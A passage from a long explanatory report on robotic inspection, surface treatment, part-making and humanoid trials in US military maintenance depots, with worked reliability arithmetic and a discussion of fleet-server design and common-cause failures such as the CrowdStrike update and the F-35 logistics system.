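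Gecko also claims to identify structural problems "up to 50 times faster" than traditional methods and to save up to $8 million in repairs per ship. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Awards $300M Contract to Robotic-Inspection Startup Gecko* and MarineLink's *Gecko Robotics' USN Contract Expands to $300m* (2026) both attribute the speed figure to the company, so neither independently confirms it. The best supporting evidence is Gecko's statement that scanning one flight deck avoided more than three months of potential delay. Gecko says this is based on Navy data, but it doesn't provide the data or explain the calculation. The Navy could check the speed claim by having a manual team and a robot measure the same plates. It would have to include preparation and analysis in both times and compare the thickness readings.

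Even if a robot really did make inspection fifty times faster, the whole repair period would shrink by a much smaller factor. Suppose a ship spends 300 days in the yard, including 50 days of inspection during which other work stops. If the robot cuts those 50 days to one, the ship leaves after 251 days, or 16 percent sooner. The direct saving is smaller if other work can continue during the inspection.

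### Sanding, blasting and coating

Before repainting a worn part, a depot has to remove the old coating and any corrosion. Workers sand the part or blast it with abrasive grains, then clean it and spray on a new coating. The work is tiring and exposes people to dust and fumes, so it is well suited to robots.

Factory robots do similar work by repeating a fixed program. This works well when every part has the same shape and sits in the same place, but worn parts vary. One panel may have a dent, and the next may have an old patch that stands above the surface.

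Suppose a robot follows a fixed path with a spring-mounted sanding pad, and each millimetre of compression adds 10 newtons of force. The programmer sets the path so that the spring compresses by 2 mm and the pad presses with 20 newtons. If part of the surface is 2 mm too high, the force doubles and the pad may sand through the coating into the metal. If it is 2 mm too low, the pad exerts no force and leaves the corrosion behind.

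GrayMatter Robotics sells robots for this work that scan each part's shape instead of following the same fixed path every time. According to NCMS's *AI-Powered Robotic Maintenance Repair and Overhaul*, software uses the scan and the operator's preferences to plan a path. The robot then sands, blasts or sprays the part and checks the result. When sanding, it adjusts its force as it goes. GrayMatter claims more than 50 installed systems and 30 million square feet of treated surface, but doesn't say how much of this was military work or how often people had to redo it. The final check is also less useful if it relies on a sensor that misread the part during the first scan.

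Warner Robins has had robots for such work for several years. By 2021 it had one for radomes, the covers that protect an aircraft's radar. Robins Air Force Base's *WR-ALC Robotics systems keep maintenance workers safe from hazards* lists scanning, sanding and milling among the robot's abilities. The robot is purpose-built, although it can handle radomes from four types of aircraft.

The depot has also tried more adaptable software from Palladyne AI, which maps a curved surface and keeps the tool at the right distance and angle. In blasting, a nozzle held too close can damage the part, and one held too far away can leave paint behind. By October 2024 the company had finished the first phase of a planned four-year, $13.8 million effort. A robotics expert at the depot said the software had successfully prepared curved surfaces by sanding and blasting, according to The Robot Report's *Palladyne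 AI completes Phase 1 of U.S. Air Force robot software contract* (2024). This was a demonstration, and the next phase was to test the software further on complex parts.

### Making a panel that no supplier would make

In March 2025 a storm in Texas blew two business jets into a parked C-17 from the 445th Airlift Wing. The C-17 needed a new left nose panel, but Boeing found that no supplier would make the tooling for a single part. After a failed repair, the aircraft faced at least a year in storage and another year of work, according to Hardin in *Rapid Sustainment Office produces first-of-its-kind part to repair damaged C-17*.

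Factories often press panels between heavy shaped dies, which are worth making only for a large number of parts. The Air Force's Rapid Sustainment Office instead used incremental sheet forming, which doesn't need a set of dies for each part. In the basic version, workers clamp a flat sheet by its edges, and a robot pushes a round-tipped tool around the outline of the shape, slightly deeper on each lap, until the sheet is formed.

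The metal gets thinner as it stretches. As a rough rule, the thickness of a sloping wall is the original thickness multiplied by the cosine of the wall's angle from the flat sheet. A 2 mm sheet is about 1.7 mm thick at 30 degrees but only 1 mm thick at 60 degrees. The sheet also springs back a little when workers release it. Engineers therefore have to check separately that a panel fits and that it is thick enough to be strong.

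Work on the C-17 panel began in January 2026, with help from engineers at the University of Dayton Research Institute. The wing's maintenance commander said the office delivered a part for a fit check in just over a month. Testing and a final fit check followed, and Boeing and the wing's mechanics installed the panel in July. The aircraft flew on 30 July, almost 17 months after the storm. Testing, fitting and installation therefore took most of the seven months after production began, and a faster forming robot would not shorten those steps.

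The C-17 panel was the first part made with this robotic sheet-forming system to fly on an Air Force aircraft. The method looks most useful for old aircraft that need a few parts nobody makes any more, as *Air Force uses robotic sheet forming to return damaged C-17 to flight*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, also says. But one successful panel doesn't show how often the process works on the first attempt. The office is now working on parts for other aircraft, including the F-15.

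### What a buyer should measure

According to a photo caption from Dover Air Force Base, a drone can inspect a C-5 in about 10 minutes, while people can take hours. Someone still has to examine the drone's photographs, which took nearly as long as the flying in Mighty's test.

Missed flaws are harder to count because nobody has a complete list of flaws to check against. The best test is a probability-of-detection study on samples with known flaws, but a buyer can also roughly estimate the number missed from two separate inspections of the same aircraft. On Mighty's first aircraft, the inspector with the photographs found 11 of the 13 defects that the manual inspector had found, or 85 percent. If that rate held for all defects, the 21 found in the photographs would imply a total of about 25. The two inspections found 23 different defects between them, so both would have missed about two.

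The same calculation for the second aircraft gives a rate of 44 percent and about four defects that both inspectors missed. The true numbers are probably higher, since both inspectors are likely to miss the defects that are hardest to see. Depots can check further by recording every flaw that mechanics find after they open up the aircraft.

Buyers should measure missed flaws and false alarms both for the software alone and for inspectors using it, because software that scores well on its own can still make inspectors less accurate.

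For surface treatment and part-making, rework matters more. Suppose a person needs six hours to sand a part and a robot needs two. If a person has to redo one part in four from the start, the average rises to 3.5 hours per part, which is still a saving but much less than the advertised two-thirds. Buyers should count ruined parts separately, since a scrapped panel can cost far more than the labour.

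The last figure is the total number of days from an aircraft's or ship's arrival to its return to service. A depot could compare similar aircraft serviced with and without the robots over the same period. It should measure delays against the original deadlines, not the revised ones. It should also record how much unplanned work each aircraft needed, because a few badly corroded ones could make a useful robot seem ineffective.

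## General-purpose robots on trial in depots and in the field

The drones and four-legged robots at Warner Robins can photograph an access panel, but they can't open it. To automate tasks like this, a depot could buy a purpose-built machine for each one, or buy one general-purpose robot and have it learn each in turn. Armed forces are now paying for trials of general-purpose robots, mostly humanoids.

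### When one robot is cheaper than four

Suppose, using invented figures, that a depot has four jobs for robots: opening panels, holding a sensor against the aircraft, fetching parts and wiping surfaces. Each job takes two hours a day. A purpose-built robot for any one of them costs $100,000, and a general-purpose robot that does all four at the same speed costs $250,000. The four purpose-built robots cost $400,000 in total, and each is idle for six hours of an eight-hour shift. The general-purpose robot works the whole shift and saves the depot $150,000.

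If the general-purpose robot works half as fast, the jobs take 16 hours a day and the depot needs two robots, for $500,000. It also loses its advantage if the work grows. Once each job takes eight hours a day, the depot needs four general-purpose robots for $1 million, while four purpose-built ones still cost $400,000. A general-purpose robot therefore suits a depot with many small, varied jobs, while a purpose-built one is better for steady work such as scanning disks at Tinker.

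The price comparison leaves out breakdowns. If one robot does all four jobs, a breakdown stops all of them. The comparison also leaves out changes in the work. When the military retires an aircraft type, a depot can retrain and retest a general-purpose robot but may have to scrap a special-purpose one.

Mechanics can already do all four jobs and climb ladders, so a humanoid in a depot competes more with them than with other robots. It saves labour only if mechanics spend less time helping it than they would spend doing the job themselves.

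### What Digit can lift, reach and hold

Digit is a humanoid robot made by Agility Robotics, an Oregon company. Customers mostly use it to move plastic storage boxes, called totes, around warehouses and factories. The current model is Digit 4. Agility unveiled its successor, Digit 5, in September 2026 and expects to give some customers early access in the first half of 2027. Agility's *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* gives the company's own figures for the new model's abilities.

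Digit 5 can repeatedly lift 50 pounds (22.7 kg), 40 percent more than before. That is plenty for an inspection sensor or a light panel, but many aircraft parts weigh far more. The robot itself weighs 284 pounds. (South gives Digit's weight as 65 pounds, which can't be right for this model.)

Digit can reach up to 7.2 feet, compared with 5.5 feet for Digit 4. From the hangar floor, it could reach the lower parts of a transport aircraft. The tail of a C-5 stands about 65 feet high, so Digit would need a lift or a work stand to get near it, just as a person does. Agility says the robot fits through aisles and doorways built for people, but makes no claim about stairs or ladders. A ladder would be especially hard because the robot would have to move one hand or foot at a time while the others held its whole weight.

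Digit has grippers for hands, which customers can swap for other tools. This suits a factory, because a simple gripper made for one kind of object can be strong and dependable. In a depot, it loses some of the advantage of a general-purpose robot, because if opening a panel and holding a sensor need different grippers, somebody has to make, test and fit both.

The battery lasts 90 minutes and recharges in nine, which allows about 7 hours 15 minutes of work in an eight-hour shift. Digit 4 runs for only twice as long as it charges, so it would work for about 5 hours 20 minutes. Drones and four-legged robots also have to stop to charge, but a robot arm plugged into the wall can work all day.

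Agility's announcement gives no working speed or price, the two numbers that determined the result in the invented example above. Agility does report that Digit 4 has moved more than 100,000 totes with "approximately 98% accuracy while on-task" at a warehouse near Atlanta run by the logistics company GXO. If this means that two moves in 100 go wrong, a depot job with 50 steps of similar difficulty would contain one error on average. An error in a depot could dent an aircraft or leave a loose fastener inside it, which would be more serious than dropping a tote in a warehouse.

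### The contract for Digit at Warner Robins

On 3 December 2026 Asylon and Agility announced an 18-month project to add Digit to the aircraft inspections at Warner Robins. Asylon Robotics (2026) called it a "multi-million-dollar" contract, but the Air Force's award notice of 1 December lists $1,999,698, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (2026). That is $302 below the $2 million ceiling for awards of this kind given by Granted AI, a site that lists government grants.

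The money comes from Small Business Innovation Research, a US government scheme that pays small companies to develop technology. Most projects start with a feasibility study, but this one skipped it by going "Direct-to-Phase II". HigherGov's *Humanoid Robotic Fleet Management* reproduces the original call for proposals, in which the Air Force asks mainly for software that can manage different makes of humanoid and match tasks to each robot's abilities. The Air Force says existing fleet software often isn't flexible or robust enough for humanoids that do more than move materials.

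Nexithon Technologies concludes that the Air Force is really buying a system for dispatching machines, of which Digit is one. The call for proposals supports this reading because it never mentions Digit. Asylon will connect Digit to DroneIQ, which already controls the drones and four-legged robots in the MARIA trial, and add an AI-based fleet manager.

The companies hope to cut task times by up to 50 percent and have one operator run at least five robots. In their announcement, they also mention reducing inspections "from days or weeks to hours". 商傳媒's *美空軍引進人形機器人檢查戰機 檢修時間估縮減五成* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, includes both time savings in the same sentence, but they are hard to reconcile, since halving a four-week inspection still leaves two weeks. The companies haven't explained the difference, but the 50 percent may apply to single tasks and the larger saving to a whole inspection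 with many robots working at once.

An airline trial suggests that drones could let a depot reach the 50 percent target on some tasks without Digit. In 2019, Austrian Airlines tried drones on inspections of Airbus aircraft that normally took four to ten hours, and finished in under two, according to AVweb's *Autonomous Aircraft Inspection Test Planned At Warner Robins*. Those times don't carry over to a C-5, because the aircraft were airliners and the drones looked only for structural and paint damage.

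The Air Force's test would show whether the fleet-management software helps, but it might not show whether the humanoid does. It requires Asylon to run a physical fleet that includes a humanoid, another kind of mobile robot and a fixed industrial robot, and to measure how much better they perform under the fleet manager than when run one at a time. To find out whether the humanoid, Digit, helps, the depot would have to compare similar inspections with and without it and count how often a person had to step in.

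The companies haven't published which inspection tasks Digit will do, or on which aircraft. According to Nexithon Technologies, they also haven't disclosed the robot's model, the number of Digits, Agility's share of the money or the date of the first inspection. The announcement's date doesn't reliably show when work starts, either. HigherGov's *Notice of Award* (2026), which appears to record the MARIA contract, dates from February 2026, five months before Asylon announced it.

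The project has no results yet. If the 18 months run from the award date, it will end around June 2028. The Air Force expects the system to reach level 7 or 8 on its nine-level scale of technical readiness by then. Level 7 is a prototype that works in a realistic setting, and level 8 is a finished system that has passed its tests. Even reaching level 8 would not commit the Air Force to buying any humanoids.

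Agility's commercial record is also weaker than its announcements suggest. The company reports more than $300 million in conditional orders for Digit 5. Nexithon Technologies counted one customer-confirmed site, and revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026.

### How long a reliability test takes

Agility says that Digit 4 robots have worked more than 65,000 hours. To judge their reliability, a buyer would also need to know how often they failed. Agility's fleet software tracks the mean time between incidents, but the announcement doesn't give the figure. Over 65,000 hours, there would be about 65 failures if the robots failed once every 1,000 hours on average, or about 650 if they failed once every 100 hours.

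A depot can run its own test. Suppose it wants to show that a robot goes at least 1,000 hours between failures on average, where a failure is any stop that needs a person to fix it. If failures strike at random and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in T hours of operation is:

P = e^(−T/M)

Here M is the true mean time between failures, and e is about 2.718. As in the test with 29 cracks, 95 percent confidence means that a robot at the limit, with an M of 1,000 hours, would pass only 5 percent of the time. Setting P to 0.05 and M to 1,000 gives a T of 2,996 hours, or roughly 3,000.

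Five robots each working eight hours a day would complete the 3,000-hour test in 75 days. Stopping to charge would extend that to about 82 days at the battery figures for Digit 5, and about 112 at those for Digit 4. A single robot working eight full hours a day would need about 375 working days, the entire 18 months of the Warner Robins project.

A good robot can still fail once during the test, but the depot would then have to extend the test to about 4,740 hours to support the same claim, or 119 days with five robots. With two failures, it would need about 6,300 hours, or 157 days.

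The test is also risky for the manufacturer. A robot that averages 1,000 hours between failures has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 hours without one. To have an even chance, it would have to average more than 4,300 hours. A company may therefore refuse to let a contract depend on such a test, even if its robot is good enough for the job.

Robots that pass the test may still fail soon afterward. Each of the five robots works only 600 hours in 75 days. If their knee joints wear out after 800 hours, the test will end before any robot breaks down, and then all five may break down within a few weeks of each other. The formula can't predict this because it assumes a constant failure rate. Detecting this kind of wear requires running at least one robot for much longer or testing the joints separately.

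Software causes a similar problem. Five robots running the same program are a weak test of it if they all do the same job in the same bay, because a situation that would make it fail may never arise. As with crack detection, a software update strictly means starting the test again, but correcting a spelling mistake on a screen would not justify restarting a 75-day test. The depot needs to decide beforehand which changes require a restart.

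Digit's 65,000 hours don't help a depot much either, since the robot spent most of them moving totes.

### Nine demonstrations at Quantico

*xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers* (Hepburn, 2025) describes a contest the US Army held to find out how far humanoid technology had come. Companies could enter a complete humanoid or a part of one, such as a power system or sensors. Ten finalists would each receive $25,000. The Army could then award $75,000 each to up to two complete humanoids and $30,000 each to up to three parts. It also set aside up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts, which is less than the Digit project will cost.

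The contest drew 103 papers. Kent reports in *How Robotics Competition Champions are Shaping the Future of Military Tech* that nine of the ten finalists showed their technology at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia on 9 and 10 September 2026, and that the Army named five winners the next day. The Army partnered on the contest with the Humanoid Community of Collaboration, a group set up in December 2023 to coordinate work on humanoids across the armed forces.

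Only one winner, IHMC Robotics, entered a complete humanoid. Its robot, Alex, has armour and impact-resistant joints, and combines its own software with human control. ACES Group and Hydroplane won with power systems. Ras Labs makes fingertip sensors that feel force, slip and the shape of an object, and Velocity Explorations writes software that turns a commander's intent into separate actions for a robot.

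Alex failed to fill a bucket at Quantico and later collapsed, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*. Robert Griffin of IHMC told Terrill that the contest's requirements went beyond the state of the art. A single short demonstration proves little about a robot's reliability, whether the robot fails or succeeds. But Alex struggled with a bucket, so it is a long way from being able to replace a fastener inside a wheel well.

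Four of the contest's five winners work on power, touch or command software, which suggests that the difficulties lie in those areas. The contest doesn't rank the whole industry, though, because its rules excluded companies that already had government contracts for related work, which may have kept out some of the more experienced ones.

Touch matters most for maintenance. When a mechanic starts a bolt by hand, their fingers hide it, so they feel whether it has caught the thread or gone in crooked. A robot that relies on cameras also loses sight of the bolt, and it may keep turning and ruin the thread.

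Power is a greater problem in the field. Digit 5 runs ten times as long as it charges, so its charger has to supply at least ten times the power that the robot uses on average. At that ratio, a humanoid that used 500 watts (an invented figure) would need a charger that supplies at least 5 kilowatts. A depot can provide that from its mains supply, but a unit in a forest needs a generator and fuel. A 90-minute battery also limits the robot's range. At one metre a second, it could walk 1.8 km, work for half an hour and walk back before the battery was empty. The humanoid group is already using the contest's results in its work on power supply, according to LB.ua's *Армія США обрала пятьох переможців конкурсу з робототехніки xTechHumanoid* (2026).

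JROBOT, a group of people who work on robots for military maintenance, planned to watch the demonstrations during its own meeting near Quantico from 9 to 11 September. The agenda, in *Joint Summit Robotics in Sustainment 9* from the manufacturing research group NCMS, gave members two days at the demonstrations and the last morning to prepare a briefing for senior leaders. One aim was to influence what the services spend on robots for logistics, manufacturing and maintenance. NCMS published the agenda before the event, so it doesn't show what the members concluded.

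### Phantom and the plan to repair drones

Foundation Future Industries is developing a humanoid called Phantom for military use. It has $24 million in research contracts, about twelve times the value of the Digit award. Research contracts pay for development and tests, not orders for robots. OECD's *Pentagon Awards $24M Contract for AI-Enabled Humanoid Military Robots* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes the money as a single contract. It also names Eric Trump, a son of the US president, as a backer of the company.

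In February 2026 Foundation sent two Phantom robots to Ukraine. A robot that carries supplies or enters a building first keeps a soldier out of danger, which is attractive to an army under constant drone attack. But Phantom can carry only about 44 pounds, and a full five-gallon water can would reach or exceed that limit. The robot also isn't waterproof, a serious drawback in a Ukrainian spring, and jamming could cut the radio link to its operator. Two robots are enough for a trial, and Foundation could learn a lot from it about mud, cold and lost signals, but it doesn't amount to deployment by the Ukrainian army.

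A co-founder of Foundation has proposed that humanoids travel with drones and maintain them. Much of this work may not need a humanoid, because a purpose-built docking station can charge a drone or change its battery. A humanoid would be more useful for irregular repairs, such as replacing a bent propeller or a broken camera mount, but these require handling small screws and a good sense of touch.

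A humanoid would also have to be worth carrying. If a drone costs $500, a unit may do better to throw it away and bring ten spares than to transport a humanoid with its charger and fuel. The idea makes more sense for large, expensive drones at a site too dangerous for mechanics, although someone would still eventually have to maintain the humanoid.

Given Foundation's history, an army should see Phantom do a job, in the rain if possible, before relying on the company's description of the robot. Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, previously ran Synapse, a financial-technology company that went bankrupt in 2024 and left many people unable to access their savings. That year General Motors told CNBC that it had never invested in Foundation, after the start-up's fundraising material had claimed close ties with the carmaker. None of this shows that Phantom doesn't work.

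Chinese researchers are studying military humanoids too. Reuters reviewed this research in September 2026 and found no armed humanoid in an operational unit, though an outside review could miss a secret programme. Still, research projects and prototypes are not enough to support the claim that China already fields humanoids and the United States must therefore buy them quickly.

### Wheels, tracks or legs?

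Most jobs for a ground robot don't require a human shape. A robot on wheels or tracks can carry a heavy load close to the ground, doesn't need its motors to hold it up, and stays where it is if it loses power on level ground. A humanoid has to keep balancing even when it stands still, and it can fall if its motors stop.

A robot that falls beside an aircraft can do more harm than one that falls in an empty warehouse. If the centre of mass of Agility's 129 kg Digit 5 dropped by 0.75 metres, the fall would release about 950 joules, as much as a 10 kg toolbox dropped from nearly 10 metres. Only part of that energy would reach the aircraft, but aircraft skin is thin. Agility has designed Digit 5 to steer around people, and to stop or sit down when they come too close. Sitting down is better than cutting the power, which could make the robot fall, but it takes time and clear floor space.

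The Army's more urgent requests don't depend on humanoids either. In February 2026 it sought prototype ground robots that companies could deliver quickly, for resupply and for breaching (clearing a way through obstacles such as minefields). Defense Daily's *Army Exploring New Effort To Rapidly Deliver Ground Robots For Breaching, Resupply* reports that the Army wanted to know what was already available. For both jobs, a low, heavy vehicle that can tow or push is a better starting point than a robot that carries 44 pounds.

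Supporters of humanoids reply that robots must work in places already built for people. Daniel Diez, Agility's president, makes this argument about Warner Robins, where everything from the work stands to the tools suits a human body. The depot could avoid rebuilding these spaces by using a robot that fits them.

This is a good argument for arms and a human reach but a weaker one for legs, because a hangar has a flat concrete floor made for rolling aircraft and heavy equipment. A wheeled base with two arms and a lifting column could reach the same panels without having to balance on two feet. It would also be a general-purpose robot and could carry a bigger battery. In its call for proposals, the Air Force claims that humanoid robots have proved the most versatile in industry, but it cites no comparison with wheeled robots that have arms.

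The case for legs is stronger in buildings with stairs, and strongest inside a ship. Sailors step over raised door sills, climb steep ladders, squeeze past pipes and turn valves by hand. A wheeled robot could get stuck at a door sill. The Navy can't widen the passages of a ship already in service to let robots through, so a mobile robot often needs legs to work there at all.

Four-legged robots are an alternative to humanoids. They can climb ordinary stairs, have a lower centre of mass and can carry an arm to open doors. They would struggle on a near-vertical ladder, where a humanoid with good hands might eventually do better. The Navy could compare the two by sending both through the same ship and counting the doors, ladders and valves each one can handle. The test should also include a sailor, since many ships will have one nearby who could do the same job.

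## Connecting a fleet to shared servers

Robots that work in the same bay have to keep out of each other's way and avoid repeating each other's work. In the invented five-robot bay, two drones that chose their own jobs might both photograph the left wing and miss the right one. The robots could message each other directly, but linking every pair takes 10 connections for five robots and 190 for 20. With a central server, each robot needs only one connection.

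### What the robots share

The fleet manager keeps a single list of jobs, so it can assign the rest of the wing to the other drone when one drone's battery runs low. It also keeps a map of the bay and the aircraft. If a four-legged robot finds a new work stand beside the wing, the server can add the stand to the map before a drone gets there. The shared map also lets the humanoid place its sensor on the same rivet a drone photographed. But if someone enters the aircraft's position wrong by half a metre, every robot will repeat the error.

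Login credentials are the passwords or cryptographic keys that a robot and a server use to prove their identities to each other. Without them, anyone with a suitable radio could send the robot an order. Keeping the valid credentials in a list on the server lets the depot admit or bar any robot by changing that one list.

Over-the-air updates let engineers correct a fault once and send the correction to every robot. The savings are greater for a learned control model, which is expensive to train but can be copied for almost nothing. If one robot mishandles a panel, engineers can use a recording of the mistake to train the model that every robot runs.

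Shared maintenance records let a mechanic compare a patch of corrosion with a photograph from the aircraft's last visit, even if a different robot took it.

### DroneIQ at Warner Robins

DroneIQ, the software in the MARIA trial, is an example of a fleet manager. According to SBCC, it handles the trial's mission planning, data collection and analysis. Most other public information about DroneIQ comes from Asylon's marketing to security customers, for whom the company first developed its robots.

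Crowley (2026), in *Take Security Operations Automation from Novelty to Operational Reality*, explains that DroneIQ can send a drone or ground robot to check an alarm before any person acts, under rules the customer sets. It can also connect to alarm panels, electric fences and door control systems. A depot might not use any of these connections, but they suggest how far a fleet manager can reach beyond the robots. Asylon trains its detection software on data from more than 325,000 missions.

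According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the system's layers besides DroneIQ are the Boston Dynamics robot, cameras and video processors added by Asylon, and Asylon's Range software, which makes the robots move on their own. A change to any layer could alter an inspection. Digit will add another manufacturer's machine and software.

In March 2026 Asylon announced DroneIQ Overwatch, an addition for security robots that the company planned to introduce that year. Jacobs (2026), in *Asylon and NVIDIA Partner to Advance Robotic Physical AI*, reports that computers on the robots would analyse video immediately, while cloud servers would manage and refine the software models for whole fleets.

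Asylon says customers can run DroneIQ in the cloud or on their own premises. The company can operate the robots itself, help a government team run robots that the government owns, or let that team run them alone. Asylon's *TURNKEY ROBOTIC SECURITY* also describes a remote operations centre where pilots and robot specialists can command customers' robots live. At Warner Robins, contractors ran the equipment at first, and South reports that Air Force maintainers will take over.

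These descriptions leave out much of what a depot's security staff would need to know. Asylon doesn't explain what a robot does when it loses its link, who can issue or cancel its credentials, or how the company tests updates and reverses bad ones. It also doesn't say whether Warner Robins uses the cloud version, or whether the remote centre could command robots there. Asylon may have given the Air Force these details privately, since some of them would help an attacker.

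### Where to put the server

The simplest choice for a depot is to connect its robots to the maker's cloud. The maker maintains the servers, and its fixes reach every customer at once. If the depot's outside connection fails, new jobs stop arriving and the cloud can't analyse photographs, although a drone can usually finish a path it has already loaded.

The pause button is a more serious problem. If the operator's command has to go through the cloud to reach a robot ten metres away, the button won't work when the connection is down. The bay therefore needs a separate way to stop the robots locally.

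An intruder who controls the maker's server may be able to see photographs and command robots at every base that uses it. An intruder who can also send updates could change how all those robots move. Separate accounts for each base limit the damage unless the intruder takes over an administrator's account that covers every base.

A server on the base can keep assigning jobs when the outside connection fails, but work in the bay still stops if that server crashes or the local radio network goes down. An intruder who breaks into the server gets the robots, photographs and credentials of one base instead of many. But the base has to maintain and guard the server, which a small computer staff may do less well than a large cloud company. One bad update from the maker could also affect every base if they all install updates without checking them.

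In another design, each robot carries everything it needs to finish a job alone. Exyn Technologies makes mapping robots that are meant to work without satellite navigation, communications or continuous human control. According to AVweb, it planned to begin operations at Warner Robins in January 2027, after a demonstration in October. If the link fails, such a robot finishes its job and delivers the data later, but the depot cannot give it new work, warn it about a hazard or tell it to stop. A sensible limit would be to let the robot finish its current pass along the fuselage and then park.

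An attacker gains less by taking over the server when the robots don't depend on it from minute to minute. The attacker could still plant a false job or update for the robots to collect when they reconnect. Each robot also becomes more valuable to steal, because it holds its own maps, software and credentials.

If the outside connection fails for four hours while all five robots have work to do, the cloud design loses 20 robot-hours and the on-base design loses none, ignoring jobs already under way. Robots that each carry an hour of work lose 15 robot-hours, because they run out of jobs after the first hour. If the base's server is down for four hours instead, the on-base design loses 20 robot-hours.

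Depots can combine the designs. For example, a base could keep job assignment and the stop command on its own server, give each robot an hour's work, and use the cloud only for storage and training.

### When all five robots stop

If each of the five robots in the bay is unavailable 2 percent of the time and they fail independently, the chance that all five are out at a given moment is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. In a bay that runs around the clock, all five would be out together for about a tenth of a second a year.

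Now suppose that a tenth of that 2 percent comes from a shared cause that stops all five robots, such as a server crash. This is a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables several machines that were counted on to fail separately. The chance that all five are out becomes:

P ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Here q is the fraction of time that one robot is unavailable, β is the share of that time due to the common cause, and n is the number of robots. With q at 0.02, β at 0.1 and n at 5, the first term is 0.002 and the second is about 2 in a billion. All five robots are therefore unavailable at once about 0.2 percent of the time, or 17.5 hours a year. That is more than 600,000 times the earlier figure, although each robot is still unavailable 2 percent of the time.

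Buying five more robots would hardly change the result, because the server crash would stop them too. Better motors and batteries would shrink only the second term, which is already negligible. Cutting β from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce the 17.5 hours to under two. Engineers who study nuclear plants call β the beta factor and have used it to judge backup equipment since the 1970s. The value of a tenth is only an illustration, and a depot would have to estimate its own from its outage log.

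A shared cause of failure matters less if the bay already depends on one machine. Suppose a full inspection needs at least one drone, one four-legged robot and the humanoid. The bay has no spare humanoid, so about 2.1 percent of the time it can't do the full inspection, with or without the shared cause. Buying a second humanoid would help more than improving the server, at least until the server became the main remaining problem.

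The same arithmetic applies to software that looks for damage. Suppose five robots photograph the same surface, and the software misses 2 percent of flaws in each robot's pictures. If the misses are independent, about 3 flaws in a billion will escape all five robots. But if a tenth of the misses come from a gap in the shared software, such as a kind of corrosion missing from its training pictures, about 0.2 percent of flaws, or 20 in every 10,000, will escape all five.

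A gap in the software is harder to notice than a server crash, which stops the robots and leads someone to call for help. If the gap makes five robots miss the same corrosion, the screen shows five clean results, which look like strong evidence that the aircraft is sound.

As with engine disks, a different inspection method is a better second check than another robot with the same software. Software from another supplier might also help, but less if both suppliers trained their models on similar photographs. A human inspector is only partly independent, because the inspectors in Mighty's test tended to trust the software when they were unsure.

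### The CrowdStrike update

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 is a well-known example of a common-cause failure. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where it can watch for attacks but where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July the company sent out a small file that described new attack methods. The software tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and computers running it crashed.

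CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a fix. Technicians had to go to individual machines, start them in a special mode and delete the file.

Some customers had kept their CrowdStrike software a version or two behind so that others would encounter any faults first. This didn't protect them, because the setting covered new versions of the program but not the smaller files that specified what it should detect. A robot fleet could have the same gap if a depot tests every program update but automatically installs new maps, flight paths and learned models. Any of those files can change where a robot goes. Testing each one on a single robot first would catch many errors, though not those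 that appear only in rare conditions.

No attacker was involved. A robot that crashes at startup would also need a technician to visit it, and in the field the technician might have to cross dangerous ground to reach it.

### The F-35's logistics system

The F-35 fighter has for years depended on a central system, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), to track its parts and maintenance. In 2016 GAO warned that data from the whole US fleet passed through one entry point and then one main computer unit, with no backup for either. A failure of either could have taken the fleet offline.

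GAO's March 2020 report on redesigning ALIS described a more ordinary problem. Electronic records for parts were often missing or wrong, and ALIS would then signal that an aircraft should stay on the ground even when mechanics knew that the right parts were in place. One Air Force unit estimated that it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on extra tasks and workarounds, roughly the working time of 22 people. Squadron leaders sometimes flew aircraft despite the warnings. People who are used to overriding false warnings may also override a true one.

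In January 2020, the Pentagon announced a replacement, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), which it aimed to have fully working by the end of 2022. The F-35 Joint Program Office installed the first 14 sets of new hardware between July 2021 and January 2022. Inside Defense reported at the time that these servers could run both the old ALIS software and future ODIN programs, but that work on the new programs had slowed.

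The change was still incomplete in the latest public accounts. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the Pentagon test office's review of fiscal 2025, describes ALIS as the system in use for tracking maintenance and ODIN as its replacement. The test office wants the programme to confirm that it has fixed the security weaknesses in ALIS before moving the old software onto ODIN, since they would otherwise carry over to the new servers. The wider F-35 programme completed only three of the nine cybersecurity tests planned for that year, mainly because the test team lost staff.

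In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* reported a $47.6 million order that includes work on the transition. A June 2026 copy of the F-35 Joint Program Office's *Alis/Odin Autonomic Logistics Information System / Operational Data Integrated Network* still described ODIN's cloud design in the future tense.

ALIS is not to blame for most of the F-35's poor readiness. GAO's *F-35 SUSTAINMENT* (2026) found that the share of time the aircraft could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025. The programme office's review identified slow depot repairs and trouble buying parts as root causes. Better logistics software might help to order the parts sooner, but suppliers would still have to produce them.

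Another F-35 database, which holds parts records, can record changes in real time but isn't connected to the main contractors' own systems. The contractors report on the shared stock of spare parts every quarter, so some entries may be more than three months out of date, according to UA.News' *Pentagon nie może śledzić ponad 17 tys. części do F-35*, a Polish-language summary of a GAO audit. In one submission from December 2025, only 29 percent of the records had serial numbers. A robot fleet could easily have the same problem. A central server won't give a depot a current picture of its robots or aircraft if the people and systems that supply the data send it late or incomplete.

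### An hour adrift off California

In August 2025 a Starlink outage cut the connection to two dozen unmanned US Navy boats during a test off California, and the boats drifted for almost an hour. Jeans (2026) reported this for Reuters in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, based on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter. Jeans calls the outage global, but heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* dates it to 18 August and limits it to parts of North America.

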